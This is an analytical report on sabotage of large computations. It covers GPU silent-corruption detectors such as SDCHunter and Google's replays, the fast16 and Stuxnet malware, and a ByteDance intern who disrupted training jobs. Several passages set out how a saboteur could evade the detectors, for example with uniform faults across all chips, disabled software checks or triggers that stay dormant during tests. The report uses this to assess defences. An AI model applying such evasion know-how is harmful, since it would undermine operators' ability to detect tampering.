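Zheng and colleagues built SDCHunter to find faulty GPUs without waiting for the loss to change. It compares the numbers inside the model, which requires healthy hardware to give exactly the same answer every time. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In bfloat16, for example, numbers between 256 and 512 come in steps of 2. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again, whereas adding the two ones first gives 258.

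In a large run, a network fault can change the order in which chips add their gradients, which alters the loss even when every chip is working correctly. ByteDance prevents this by keeping the order of additions and communication fixed and making random choices repeatable. These settings stay on throughout production training. Zheng and colleagues report that the settings changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

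SDCHunter starts when something looks wrong, such as a loss spike or an unexplained crash. It reloads a checkpoint, divides the data-parallel replicas into two halves and feeds both halves the same data, so each replica should exactly match one in the other half. SDCHunter then compares fingerprints of the data that pass between successive blocks of layers. If two replicas differ and there is no majority to show which is wrong, it runs a third on spare machines known to be healthy.

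Once SDCHunter has found the faulty replica, ByteDance removes that replica's machines and resumes training on the rest, usually within an hour of the alarm. SDCHunter then searches for the exact GPU offline. It replays the same step on the suspect machines and on a healthy group, and compares the results layer by layer to find the first calculation that differs. This identifies the GPU, typically within another hour. ByteDance had handled 40 incidents this way when Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper.

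Searching in two stages limits the slowdown. Taking a fingerprint after every GPU operation added 684% to the running time, while taking fingerprints only where GPUs exchange data added about 4%. Two defective GPUs also made fewer errors under heavy monitoring, probably because it changed the timing of their work.

SDCHunter caught 91% of the errors inserted in tests, on average three steps after they occurred. Watching the loss caught only 16%, after an average of 127 steps. SDCHunter also found every confirmed defective GPU in ByteDance's real cases, but this is weak evidence about GPUs that nobody had confirmed as defective.

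Very rare faults remain difficult. The first stage replays fewer than 100 steps, and a fault that strikes a share p of steps appears at least once in 100 steps with probability

1 − (1 − p)^100.

A 100-step replay has a 63% chance of reproducing a fault that occurs in one step in 100, but only a 1% chance if the fault occurs in one step in 10,000. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the data from the original failure and replaying it for longer when confirming a rare fault.

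### Google's replays

By 2023, Google was using deterministic replay, which repeats calculations to find errors. It also scanned idle machines for faulty chips and kept hot standbys. *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, is the source of the estimate of one silent corruption event every week or two.

By the time of *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's system immediately repeated any training step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums from each chip. Within a few minutes, it found chips that had begun to make intermittent errors. On earlier runs, finding them could take many hours, and Google also had to repeat many steps that might have been corrupted.

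The system replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays confirmed hardware corruption. That is 0.015% of all steps, or about one in 6,700. If each step took ten seconds, Google would have confirmed corruption about every 18.5 hours. The report does not give the step time, and one bad chip may have caused several of the confirmed cases.

Even so, the rate could well be higher than the 2023 estimate, which might simply reflect better detection or a different number of chips.

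The other 94% of the replays were false alarms, but they used less than 0.25% of the run's steps. An operator can therefore investigate many false alarms for each real one without slowing the run much. Google used far more steps, about 4.5% of those computed, on replays and rollbacks for ordinary debugging of the model. A saboteur who caused an occasional rollback would have added to an already fairly large total.

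Other developers use similar methods. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a language model trained on tens of thousands of accelerators. The training system checked for silent corruption during idle phases and used operations that give identical results when repeated.

### Testing the detectors against a deliberate fault

Like ordinary screening, these detectors can catch a tampered GPU that makes occasional errors, which supports the cancelling hypothesis. But the faults Lei and colleagues saw at ByteDance were all intermittent. A deliberate fault could instead produce the same wrong result whenever the inputs are the same, and it could affect every chip.

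| What the detector compares | Intermittent error on a few chips | Same error every time on a few chips | Same error every time on all chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A GPU's result with its own repeat | Can catch it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Totals from the product with totals from the inputs | Can catch it | Can catch it | Can catch it |
| Replicas with one another | Can catch it | Can catch it | Misses it |
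| A GPU with an independent reference | Can catch it | Can catch it | Can catch it |

The first row matters for AEGIS, which seems to repeat work on the same GPU that did it originally. A GPU that made the same mistake twice would produce two matching fingerprints. The algebraic test might still detect that the totals were wrong, but because the two results matched, AEGIS would treat the alarm as a rounding error. Repeating the work on a different GPU would prevent this, but would require moving more data.

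As a further safeguard, AEGIS compares the size of these mismatches across replicas. If one replica's mismatch is far larger than the others' (a million times, for example), AEGIS issues a warning without waiting for confirmation. This could expose a consistent fault on a few chips if the errors were large.

Comparing replicas directly is a stronger defence, and altering only some of the chips is very unlikely to defeat it. Wang lists a training configuration in which 3,072 GPUs form 512 groups of six, with every GPU in a group doing equivalent work. Suppose a saboteur altered 10% of the GPUs at random, so that they all made the same error. In about eight groups, at least half the GPUs would be altered, leaving no healthy majority. In about 230 others, the altered GPUs would be a minority and the comparison would expose them. Llama 3 had 128 replicas, so the chance of random selection altering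 half of any group would have been practically zero.

A saboteur would therefore have to alter nearly all the chips or control which chips worked together. Altering nearly all of them would require access to their design, manufacture or shared software. Fast16, a state tool that falsified calculations, spread through a network, which would make it harder to expose by repeating a calculation on another computer.

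When every replica has the same fault, SDCHunter falls back on known good machines and the manufacturer's diagnostics. These might not help if the tampering happened in the factory, because a machine from the same production line would not be an independent reference, and neither would diagnostics from a manufacturer whose own systems are compromised.

A better reference would share as little as possible with the suspect hardware. ByteDance already tests each machine by running one training step on a small model with fixed weights and inputs. If the expected answers came from another company's chips, this test could reveal an error common to the whole cluster, provided the test triggered the fault. But different chip designs add numbers in different orders, so the operator would have to tolerate small rounding differences, and very small errors could go undetected.

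The operator could also choose a few results from the actual training run and recompute them on a CPU from another manufacturer. One entry in the product of two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes 4,096 multiplications, so the check would need very little computation. It could expose a frequent error shared by every GPU, though the sample would probably miss a rare one.

SDCHunter and Google's replays begin only after something looks suspicious, so a fault that left the monitored measurements looking normal would not trigger them. Continuous checks such as AEGIS help, but they cover only part of the computation. They also run inside the training software, so a saboteur who could change that software might be able to switch them off.

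### Finding the chip without finding the cause

A software bug can also cause a mismatch. AEGIS once raised an alarm because a bug made the training software read invalid data and then overwrite part of the GPU's memory. When the hardware is at fault, the detectors identify the GPU and sometimes the operation that went wrong, but their output can't be used to tell tampering from wear or a manufacturing defect.

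Operators also have little reason to investigate further while thousands of GPUs sit idle. Wan and colleagues explicitly prioritize quick removal over precise diagnosis. When a job hangs, for example, ByteDance may remove a group of eight machines even though only one or two are likely to be faulty. This is sensible, but it means training resumes before anyone knows what went wrong.

For each defective GPU, SDCHunter's offline stage records the first calculation that went wrong and the inputs that triggered the error. An operator who kept these records could identify GPUs that share an unusual fault and send some to an independent laboratory instead of returning them all to the manufacturer. To tell tampering from a design flaw, the laboratory would have to compare the chips with the intended design, or their firmware with a trusted copy.

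## fast16: a state tool that falsified calculations

Comparing machines doesn't reveal an error if someone has made them all wrong in the same way. In April 2026 the US security company SentinelOne described fast16, malware built around 2005 to do this. It altered the results of engineering and physics simulations, and copied itself to other computers on the same network so that they would produce the same errors. It is the closest known precedent for secretly corrupting a large computation, although its targets had nothing to do with AI.

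### How it came to light

In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). SentinelOne's *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet* (2026) describes one leaked file as a list of drivers (low-level parts of an operating system) that NSA operators might find on a computer they had broken into. The file included notes on which drivers were friendly and when to pull back, to avoid clashing with another state's operation. The entry for fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on".

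That October, someone uploaded a copy of the malware to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files. *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, an article by the journalist Kim Zetter in Zero Day, reports that a SentinelOne researcher found it there in 2019. He could not work out its purpose until years later, when he and a colleague used AI to analyse it. Even in 2026, only one of the site's antivirus engines flagged the main program.

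The dates inside the files run from June to August 2005. Such dates can be forged, but these fit the other evidence. The driver does not run on Windows 7 or later, and its rules match a simulation program from 2003.

### What it changed

The driver sat between the disk and the programs on the computer. When a user started a program, the driver followed 101 rules to search the program's code for particular sequences of instructions and replace some of them in memory. Most replacements only redirected the program, but one inserted a block of arithmetic that scaled down numbers inside the simulation.

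SentinelOne searched a large collection of old software for code that matched the rules. The best matches were LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions, PKPM, a Chinese program for designing buildings, and MOHID, a Portuguese program for modelling water. In May 2026, *Fast16*, an analysis by Symantec, another security company, confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and added AUTODYN, which also simulates explosions. In both programs, fast16 acted only if the simulation included high explosives, so PKPM and MOHID now seem unlikely targets. A third part of the sabotage code may have targeted another program, which nobody has identified.

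Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis published four days after SentinelOne's, worked out the pattern of the tampering but not its purpose. The code left values unchanged below one threshold, lowered them gradually above it, and held the reduction constant beyond a second threshold. It also contained the number 19.0, which the physicist David Albright, who worked with Symantec, identified as the density of solid uranium in grams per cubic centimetre. In an implosion-type nuclear weapon, explosives compress a uranium core until a chain reaction can start. The tampering began when the simulated core reached 30 g/cm³, a density that Symantec says uranium can reach only under this kind of shock compression.

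In LS-DYNA, fast16 lowered the numbers that represent the pressure in the core. Let ρ be the core's density, ρ_end the density at which the reduction was complete, and s the share of the true value left at that point. Between 30 and ρ_end, fast16 multiplied the true value by

1 − (1 − s) × (ρ − 30) / (ρ_end − 30).

The table applies this to the settings Symantec found. The last two columns use densities of 31 and 33 because Albright thinks an early weapons programme would have reached roughly those densities.

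| Program | ρ_end | s | Error at 31 g/cm³ | Error at 33 g/cm³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LS-DYNA | 60 | 1% | 3% too low | 10% too low |
| AUTODYN, first setting | 60 | 42% | 2% too low | 6% too low |
| AUTODYN, second setting | 40 | 10% | 9% too low | 27% too low |
| AUTODYN, third setting | 47 | 10% | 5% too low | 16% too low |
| AUTODYN, fourth setting | 48 | 8% | 5% too low | 15% too low |

Albright told Zero Day that engineers would probably not have found a reduction of 1–5% unusual. At 33 g/cm³, all five settings produce reductions of more than 5%, so the engineers may well have noticed a problem. Symantec also thinks an expert might have noticed inconsistencies.

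These errors would also have grown during the simulation, because each time step starts from the results of the last. A core with too little pressure resists compression too weakly, so the next step compresses it further. When Symantec ran a tampered simulation, the core ended up denser than it should have been.

It is therefore unclear what the engineers would have concluded. Zero Day reports that the low pressure would have persuaded them that a working design had failed. But an over-compressed core could just as easily have made a poor design look good. Symantec leaves both possibilities open, along with a third, that the results made no sense.

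A follow-up post, Reversemode's *Did Israel Present a Video of Fast16 in Action?* (2026), notes that published measurements of compressed uranium become scarce above about 30 g/cm³. Engineers who doubted a result in that range would have had little published data to compare it with.

### Why it spread

Running the same simulation on a clean computer would have exposed the tampering. SentinelOne thinks fast16 copied itself to other Windows machines on the network so that a second machine would produce the same wrong result. It spread through weak or default administrator passwords, and Symantec found that it was built to stay inside the local network. The attackers therefore needed a way into one machine at the site, and the best defence was to repeat the simulation on a computer that had never been connected to the others.

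By default, fast16 did not install itself on computers that had any of 18 security products, presumably to avoid discovery. Those computers would have kept giving correct answers. The attackers had also prepared for at most ten versions of the simulation software, and the tampering worked only on those.

An engineer who switched to an unaffected version would have seen a different result, but the difference would not have proved tampering. *Numerical Differences Observed Due to Different Binaries of LS-DYNA*, by Li, Chen and Zais, reported that one car-crash model gave different results on several untampered versions. Even versions built from the same source code can round numbers differently.

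### Who made it, and against whom

The files show that the makers knew the explosives models in two specialised programs, were interested in uranium, and prepared for many versions of the software. SentinelOne also found markers from an old Unix version-control system. These are rare in Windows software from 2005, and SentinelOne takes them as a sign of engineers with a government or military background, but anything further about the makers is inference.

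SentinelOne attributes the tool to a state but does not name one. Zero Day thinks the US, Israel or another ally probably made it, partly because of the NSA list. In *Fast16 Malware* (2026), a post on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls it "probably US in origin". The list is some evidence of a US or allied origin, but it does not prove who wrote the driver, because the NSA compiled it to recognise other states' tools as well as friendly ones.

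The case for Iran as the target is also circumstantial. Albright cites the timing, the access required and the focus on uranium, and says Iranians were using both programs at the time. He does not rule out North Korea or Syria. Zero Day describes nuclear experts as certain that the target was Iran, but Albright's own institute more cautiously calls Iran a "credible target" in an assessment reprinted in Homeland Security Newswire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) found many Iranian modelling studies that probably violate the 2015 nuclear deal, but they are too recent to be good evidence about 2005.

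One difficulty for this theory is that a US intelligence assessment in 2007 concluded that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, two years before the dates in the files. Albright believes that a smaller programme continued, using computer simulations but no physical tests. If so, the simulations would have mattered more, and corrupting them would have had a greater effect.

In *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, the Chinese security company Antiy criticizes SentinelOne's disclosure as an attempt to advertise those capabilities. Even if it was, Symantec and Reversemode examined the code separately and also found that it falsified calculations.

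### Whether it worked

No public evidence shows what fast16 achieved or whether its victims ever found it. The best hint is that Symantec found rules for an older version of the software that the attackers apparently added after rules for a newer one. The engineers may have seen strange results, blamed the new version and gone back to the old one, and the attackers may then have added rules for the old version in response. This would be a good example of the hiding hypothesis, but it assumes that the attackers wrote the rules in the order they appear in the file.

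Albright expects that fast16 wasted time and lowered morale, and he doubts that the false results ever led to a faulty device. That seems plausible, since engineers who kept getting bad results would probably have tried to fix them before building anything. But he is judging the tool's likely effects without any account from the people who used the simulations.

Reversemode looked for signs of fast16's real effects in a video of a simulated implosion, which Israel's prime minister showed in 2018 as evidence of Iran's weapons work. The author estimates from the size of the core on screen that its density rose about 2.5 times, to 47 g/cm³. This is far more than an early design should achieve, and 47 also appears in fast16's settings. The author says he is not qualified to decide whether the tampering explains it.

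The match is weaker than it looks. The video was made with LS-DYNA, whereas Symantec lists 47 as a setting for AUTODYN. That setting is the density at which the reduction stops growing, and there is no particular reason to expect a tampered simulation to end there. Density also depends on the cube of the radius, so a 5% error in the core's final radius would change the estimate by about 15%.

### From a simulation to a training run

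Of fast16's features, the selective trigger applies most directly to AI training. Because the tool acted only in full-scale explosive simulations, a routine test such as a car crash simulation would have given correct results. A fault in a training cluster could likewise stay inactive during burn-in and short test jobs, which is another reason to check results from the real run.

An attacker could also make every machine in a training cluster agree on the same false result, because one altered software update could reach every replica. A reference machine used to check the results would then need software from a different source.

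The type of error carries over badly. Suppose malware lowered every gradient by 10%, much as fast16 lowered pressures. The update for a weight would become

w_new = w_old − η × 0.9g = w_old − 0.9η × g,

which is the same as training with a learning rate 10% lower. That would make little difference, and optimizers that divide each gradient by the typical size of past ones would cancel almost all of it. Even shrinking only the largest gradients would resemble the clipping that training software already does on purpose. To damage a model, a saboteur would need a different kind of error, such as a bias that always pushes the weights in the same direction.

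Later training steps can also repair much of the damage from an occasional error, whereas nothing in an explosive simulation pulls a wrong pressure back towards the true one.

A developer can also measure a model far more easily than a weapons team can measure an implosion. If Albright is right, the Iranian engineers were not running any physical tests. An AI developer sees the loss at every step and can test the model on questions with known answers, so it would notice a badly damaged model. But it could still spend weeks looking for the cause in the wrong place, the kind of delay Albright thinks fast16 caused.

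Attackers would need more inside knowledge to do this to an AI training run, however. The makers of fast16 could study their own copies of LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which are commercial products. Much of a frontier developer's training software is private and changes often, so a tool that depended on exact code sequences could stop working after an update. Keeping it working would probably require an insider or lasting access to the developer's network.

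fast16 was software and left the processors unaltered. An operator can remove software by reinstalling machines from a trusted copy, and can make it harder to hide by checking which drivers each machine has loaded, as Symantec recommends. Altered silicon would survive a reinstall, but it would be much harder to target at a particular calculation. fast16 found the right number to change by recognising the program's code, whereas a fault built into a processor's arithmetic circuits would receive only numbers and instructions, with little to show whether they belonged to a training run, a test or something else.

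## Stuxnet at Natanz: sabotage made to look like worn machines

It is unclear whether fast16 delayed anyone. Stuxnet, a later piece of malware, is better documented because international inspectors were regularly counting the machines it attacked, which were uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. These centrifuges often broke even without sabotage. The plant's engineers had built a system to keep running despite broken machines, much as Meta has for its chips, and the attackers used that system to hide their sabotage.

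*The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) names the United States and Israel as Stuxnet's main developers, relying largely on journalists' accounts because the operation was classified. The most detailed technical account is *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), by a specialist in industrial control systems whose team reverse-engineered the code.

### A plant that expected breakage

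A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas in a tall rotor. The heavier atoms gather at the wall, so the operator can draw off gas slightly richer in the lighter atoms that reactors and bombs need. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers at Natanz linked 164 of them into a cascade and grouped 18 cascades into a module.

The centrifuge at Natanz, the IR-1, was an obsolete European design that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen. According to Langner, Iran never got it to run reliably but could build new machines faster than the old ones broke. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, cite officials close to the inspectors who said that up to 10% could fail in a year. AI chips fail at a fairly similar rate. Meta blamed faulty GPUs for 148 stops in 54 days of the Llama 3 run, which would be about 6%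 of its chips a year if each stop involved a different GPU.

A broken centrifuge can destroy its neighbours, because a crashing rotor sends a pulse of hot gas down the pipes. Each machine at Natanz therefore had a vibration sensor and three fast valves that could cut it off from the cascade within milliseconds. The other machines kept running while staff replaced the broken one. If too many machines in one stage were cut off and the pressure rose, another valve released the excess gas. The control-room screens showed working centrifuges as green dots and isolated ones as grey dots. An official press photograph from 2008 shows two grey dots, and Langner takes this as a sign that nobody at the plant found them alarming.

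### Two ways to strain a rotor

The first version of Stuxnet, active by late 2007, used this protection system to attack the centrifuges. It closed many of the isolation valves, so gas kept entering a cascade but could not leave properly, and the pressure rose in the centrifuges still connected. During the attack, it replayed 21 seconds of earlier sensor readings in a loop, so the screens and software alarms showed normal operation. It also monitored the real readings and stopped before large numbers of centrifuges failed. Langner thinks the aim was to strain the rotors so that they would break early, possibly after the attack had ended.

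The second version appeared in 2009 and changed the speed of the rotors. It sped them up by about a third for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a standstill and brought them back up, which took them through speeds at which they vibrate and can break. During these changes it suspended the normal control program, so the controller's memory kept the last speed it had recorded. The frozen reading looked right because rotor speed is supposed to be constant. Many accounts, including Aanonsen's, say operators were watching replayed data during the speed changes, but Langner found the replay only in the first version.

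Both versions needed a way into control systems that had no internet connection. The first had to reach an engineer's computer directly, for example in a file on a USB stick. The second could copy itself across local networks and USB sticks, and Langner believes that contractors unknowingly carried it into the plant. He says a simple search for one file name would have shown whether a computer used to program the controllers was infected. Staff might also have heard 164 rotors slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

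### Why the attackers held back

Langner argues that the attackers could have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once but chose not to. Stuxnet's first version monitored the centrifuges closely enough to avoid catastrophic damage. The second version left the protection system working, although the attackers already had the code to disable it.

Destroying many centrifuges at once would have made the cause easier to find and, in his view, would have gained little. He estimates that destroying every operating centrifuge would have set Iran back by no more than two years, about as long as he estimates Stuxnet did. In the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 available. Pakistan lost about 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb. Slow damage also made Iran's engineers doubt their own competence.

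The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) concludes instead that the attackers changed methods because they wanted to destroy more centrifuges than the first version could. It also concludes that the second version destroyed most of the machines in each cascade it hit. The two readings are compatible if the attackers began cautiously and later grew impatient. Langner himself says that by 2009 they seemed much less worried about discovery.

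Later attacks on Iran's programme were not disguised as wear. Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* describes an explosion and fire at Natanz in 2020 that destroyed about three quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant.

### How many centrifuges broke

The clearest damage was in A26, the second module Iran installed. The table shows the status of its 18 cascades on the dates for which Albright and colleagues give inspectors' figures.

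| Date | Enriching | Under vacuum, not enriching | Out of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| August 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Albright and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 centrifuges broke in late 2009 or early 2010. The 11 cascades out of use in January held 1,804, but Iran may have disconnected some machines that still worked.

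The 1,000 lost centrifuges were more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the plant in November 2009. But only about 5,900 of those were enriching or under vacuum, and the rest could hardly have worn out. At the normal breakage rate of 10% a year, about 150 of the 5,900 would break in three months. If all 1,000 broke between the November and January inspections, that was nearly seven times the normal number.

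A bad production batch could also have caused such losses, but Albright and colleagues could not explain why poorly made machines would have run for so long before failing. The malware also contained the IR-1's normal operating frequency, 1,064 turns a second, strong evidence that it was aimed at this machine. But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the particular power controllers Stuxnet looked for, and Langner notes that nobody knows how many of the plant's controllers it infected. Stuxnet is the most likely cause of the excess breakage, but the inspectors' counts can't prove it.

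The effect of the first version is harder to establish. The institute reports that up to 20% of centrifuges crashed in the plant's early phase, and calculates that an attack might break about 30 of the 164 in a cascade, or 18%. But the attack struck only six of a module's 18 cascades, so at that rate one round would have broken about 180 of the module's 2,952 centrifuges, or 6%. Repeated attacks could explain the remaining crashes, and so could inexperienced operators, which the institute also suggests.

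### How it came to light

Aanonsen, citing a 2012 book by the journalist David Sanger, writes that managers at Natanz were convinced the damage came from human error. This would be the best evidence for the hiding hypothesis if Sanger's account were reliable, but it rests on interviews with American officials, whom Langner describes as eager to boast. Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, who is not a reliable witness either, said in November 2010 that Iran had found the virus and stopped it before it did any harm.

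The inspectors' records fit the American version better. In autumn 2009, Iran kept installing centrifuges in a third module while those in A26 were dropping out of production. That would have been an odd decision if Iran had known that malware was attacking the plant. The Washington Times (2010) reports that inspectors found no uranium going into the centrifuges on 16 November 2010. By then Stuxnet had been public for months, and Albright and colleagues suggest that Iran may have stopped the plant to remove it.

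The broken centrifuges did not lead anyone to the malware. In 2007 somebody submitted a copy of the first version to VirusTotal, but no antivirus company understood it. The second version was much easier to recognise as malware because it spread far more widely and used stolen security certificates and several previously unknown flaws in Windows. VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, found it in June 2010 and alerted the industry. That September, Langner's team published its finding that the target was Iran's nuclear programme. Langner says nobody wanted to believe this for months.

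The operation had by then lasted at least two and a half years. The second version still contained unused code from the first, and Langner says the earlier attack might never have been discovered without that code.

### How much time Iran lost

Estimates of the delay Stuxnet caused range from none to five years or more. The highest comes from the security company Kaspersky Lab, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* Langner estimates two years. In February 2011 Albright and colleagues, quoted in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, wrote that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped slow the plant's expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium.

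In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) calls the evidence that Stuxnet had any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". According to Infosecurity Magazine, she points out that the plant's performance improved every year, including the period of the supposed damage. She thinks Iran may have benefited, because it became more careful about security while the rest of the world believed its programme was in trouble.

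The production figures support Barzashka on one point. Albright and colleagues found that output rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while centrifuges were failing in large numbers. The Cato Institute reports that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. But output might have grown faster without the attack, as Barzashka accepts. There were also signs of lasting trouble. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran increases uranium stockpile, U.N. agency says* (2011) reported that production was unchanged early in 2011 although more centrifuges were running.

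Part of the disagreement is about whether delay means lost production or slower expansion. Iran had about 30 cascades enriching in June 2009 and about 24 from that November until the following August. A plant that runs a fifth below capacity for a year loses about ten weeks of production, which would barely show in a stockpile that was still growing. As for expansion, Iran had 54 cascades in place in January 2010, but only 23 were enriching. A delay of a year or more is plausible if Stuxnet was the main reason the others stood idle, but the delay it caused was much shorter if Iran lacked the skill or the parts to run them.

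Kaspersky Lab's estimate of a five-year delay is hard to reconcile with any of these figures. The evidence better fits a delay of months in production and perhaps a year or two in expansion. Even a delay that short could have had political value. *The troubling Stuxnet effect*, an opinion piece in the Christian Science Monitor, credits Stuxnet with helping to hold Iran back long enough for diplomats to reach a deal.

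### How far the comparison with a training cluster goes

Fault tolerance at Natanz both limited the damage and hid it. The first module, A24, showed no obvious breakage, and Albright and colleagues cannot tell whether Stuxnet spared it or Iran replaced its broken machines before inspectors noticed. If Iran did replace them, the repairs would have kept production going and removed the evidence. Similarly, a cluster that swaps out a tampered GPU within minutes keeps the training run going and removes evidence of the sabotage.

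Recovery was much slower at Natanz, however. Six of A26's cascades were still out of use seven months after the January 2010 inspection. According to a summary of press reporting in Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), hundreds of replacements arrived despite sanctions, but Albright and colleagues describe the supply as limited. Langner's figure of 5,000 spares seems to contradict this, but it probably refers to machines that were already installed but not enriching, since Iran had 8,856 installed in August 2010 and about 3,800 enriching. Some of those spares may not have worked. An AI company can run short of chips too, but it would have to lose a large share of them before its spares ran out.

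The attackers could also deceive everyone at Natanz from a few points in the control system. One controller handled the valves and pressure sensors of up to 984 centrifuges, and the operators had few other sources of information. Malware in a cluster's monitoring software could similarly falsify temperatures or speeds. But a training run also produces results that engineers can check, and they can reload a checkpoint and repeat the step that went wrong. Engineers at Natanz couldn't rerun a cracked rotor, and the plant's logs would have shown normal pressures and speeds when it was damaged.

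Stuxnet wore out equipment, whereas wrong arithmetic leaves a chip intact. The nearest equivalent in a data centre would be tampering with the cooling or power supply so that chips age faster. An attacker would need control of the building's systems, and the attack would use up spare chips without damaging the model. Operators could defend against it by comparing the building's readings with the temperature sensors on the chips, which the attacker might not control.

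Operators' habit of assuming that faults are accidents may be the part of the Natanz case that applies best to AI training. ByteDance's engineers spent days or weeks looking for software bugs when a GPU was at fault, but they had no particular reason to suspect sabotage. Iran did, because foreign agencies had been supplying its nuclear programme with doctored equipment for years, reportedly including power units for centrifuges at the Natanz pilot plant. Even so, a company in Belarus, rather than Iran, discovered Stuxnet.

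## The ByteDance intern: sabotage inside an AI company's training cluster

The closest public case at an AI company involves someone who already had access, whereas the makers of fast16 and Stuxnet had to break into someone else's network. In August 2024 ByteDance dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, for interfering with model training. The sabotage was done in software and altered no hardware, but its alleged effects were stopped jobs and results that nobody could reproduce, which a faulty cluster also produces.

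### What ByteDance confirmed and denied

ByteDance confirmed the dismissal only in October, after a message about it spread on the Chinese social network WeChat. According to Wu (2024), the message claimed that an intern had inserted destructive code into a large training job, affecting more than 8,000 GPUs and costing tens of millions of dollars.

ByteDance responded the next day, admitting that it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project, according to Chen in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. The intern worked on an advertising technology team. ByteDance said that its commercial projects, online services and large language models were unaffected, and that the claims about 8,000 GPUs and tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated.

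ByteDance gave no figure of its own, as Lv notes in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*. Its denial is therefore consistent with anything from a trivial loss to several million dollars. Some coverage presented $10 million in damage as a fact, including the headline of Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024). A recording about the malicious code also circulated, and it-daily's *Alleged damage of 10 million dollars* reports that someone publicly called the recording a fake the same day.

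### The lawsuit, the reply and the ruling

In November 2024 a Beijing court accepted ByteDance's lawsuit against Tian. Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that the company asked for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore* describes the target as the infrastructure for training large language models. This description conflicts with ByteDance's statement and is probably wrong, since Tian's published work with the team was on generating images.

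Shenzhen Daily's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins top AI paper award* (2024) cites a company insider who said that Tian at first denied everything, blamed another intern and reported the accusations to the police as defamation. The insider added that ByteDance sued because Tian did not seem to grasp how serious the matter was. This account, including its description of Tian's response, comes from the company's side.

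Tian gave his own account two years later in an interview with Bloomberg, which ITHome's *挑战李飞飞* and UDN's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元* both summarise. A court found that he had breached his contract, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and made him forfeit all his wages. Tian admitted acting wrongly. He said he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, and called it tit for tat. A third summary, am730's *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元*, reports that he admitted deliberately corrupting other people's training to get more computing power for himself. But am730 took its version from another outlet's retelling, which is too weak a source for such an important difference.

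Excluding wages, the award was about 6% of what ByteDance had asked for. The damage may still have been large, because a company may be unable to prove all its losses or recover them from an intern. The breach of contract also doesn't establish how Tian interfered with the training or for how long, since he could have breached his contract by shutting down one program or by sabotaging a whole team for months.

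Even the full $1.1 million claim would be small compared with the cost of a frontier run. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, it would buy 550,000 GPU-hours, which is 23 days on 1,000 GPUs or just under three days on 8,000. If part of the claim was for staff time, less computing was lost. ByteDance had reason to play down the damage in public, but in court it had reason to claim as much as possible, so the claim is more likely to be too high than too low.

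### Four versions of what happened

The most detailed allegations come from an unsigned open letter, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had given a best paper award to Tian's work on image generation. The letter's writers appear to know a good deal about the team's work, but they wanted the award withdrawn, and nobody has independently confirmed their claims.

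| Account | When | What was disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's public statement | Before the August dismissal | One model training project |
| ByteDance's internal notice | June and July 2024 | Model training tasks |
| Unsigned letter | Five months | At least two projects, including jobs on thousands of GPUs |
| Tian's interview | No dates reported | A program that another intern was running |

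According to the internal notice, which Shenzhen Daily dates to 5 November, Tian acted out of frustration over how the team shared its resources. An insider quoted by Lv said the incident happened at the end of June. If the letter is right and the sabotage lasted until the dismissal, it would have begun around March. The notice and the letter could both be accurate if ByteDance accused Tian only of what it could document, but they may also contradict each other.

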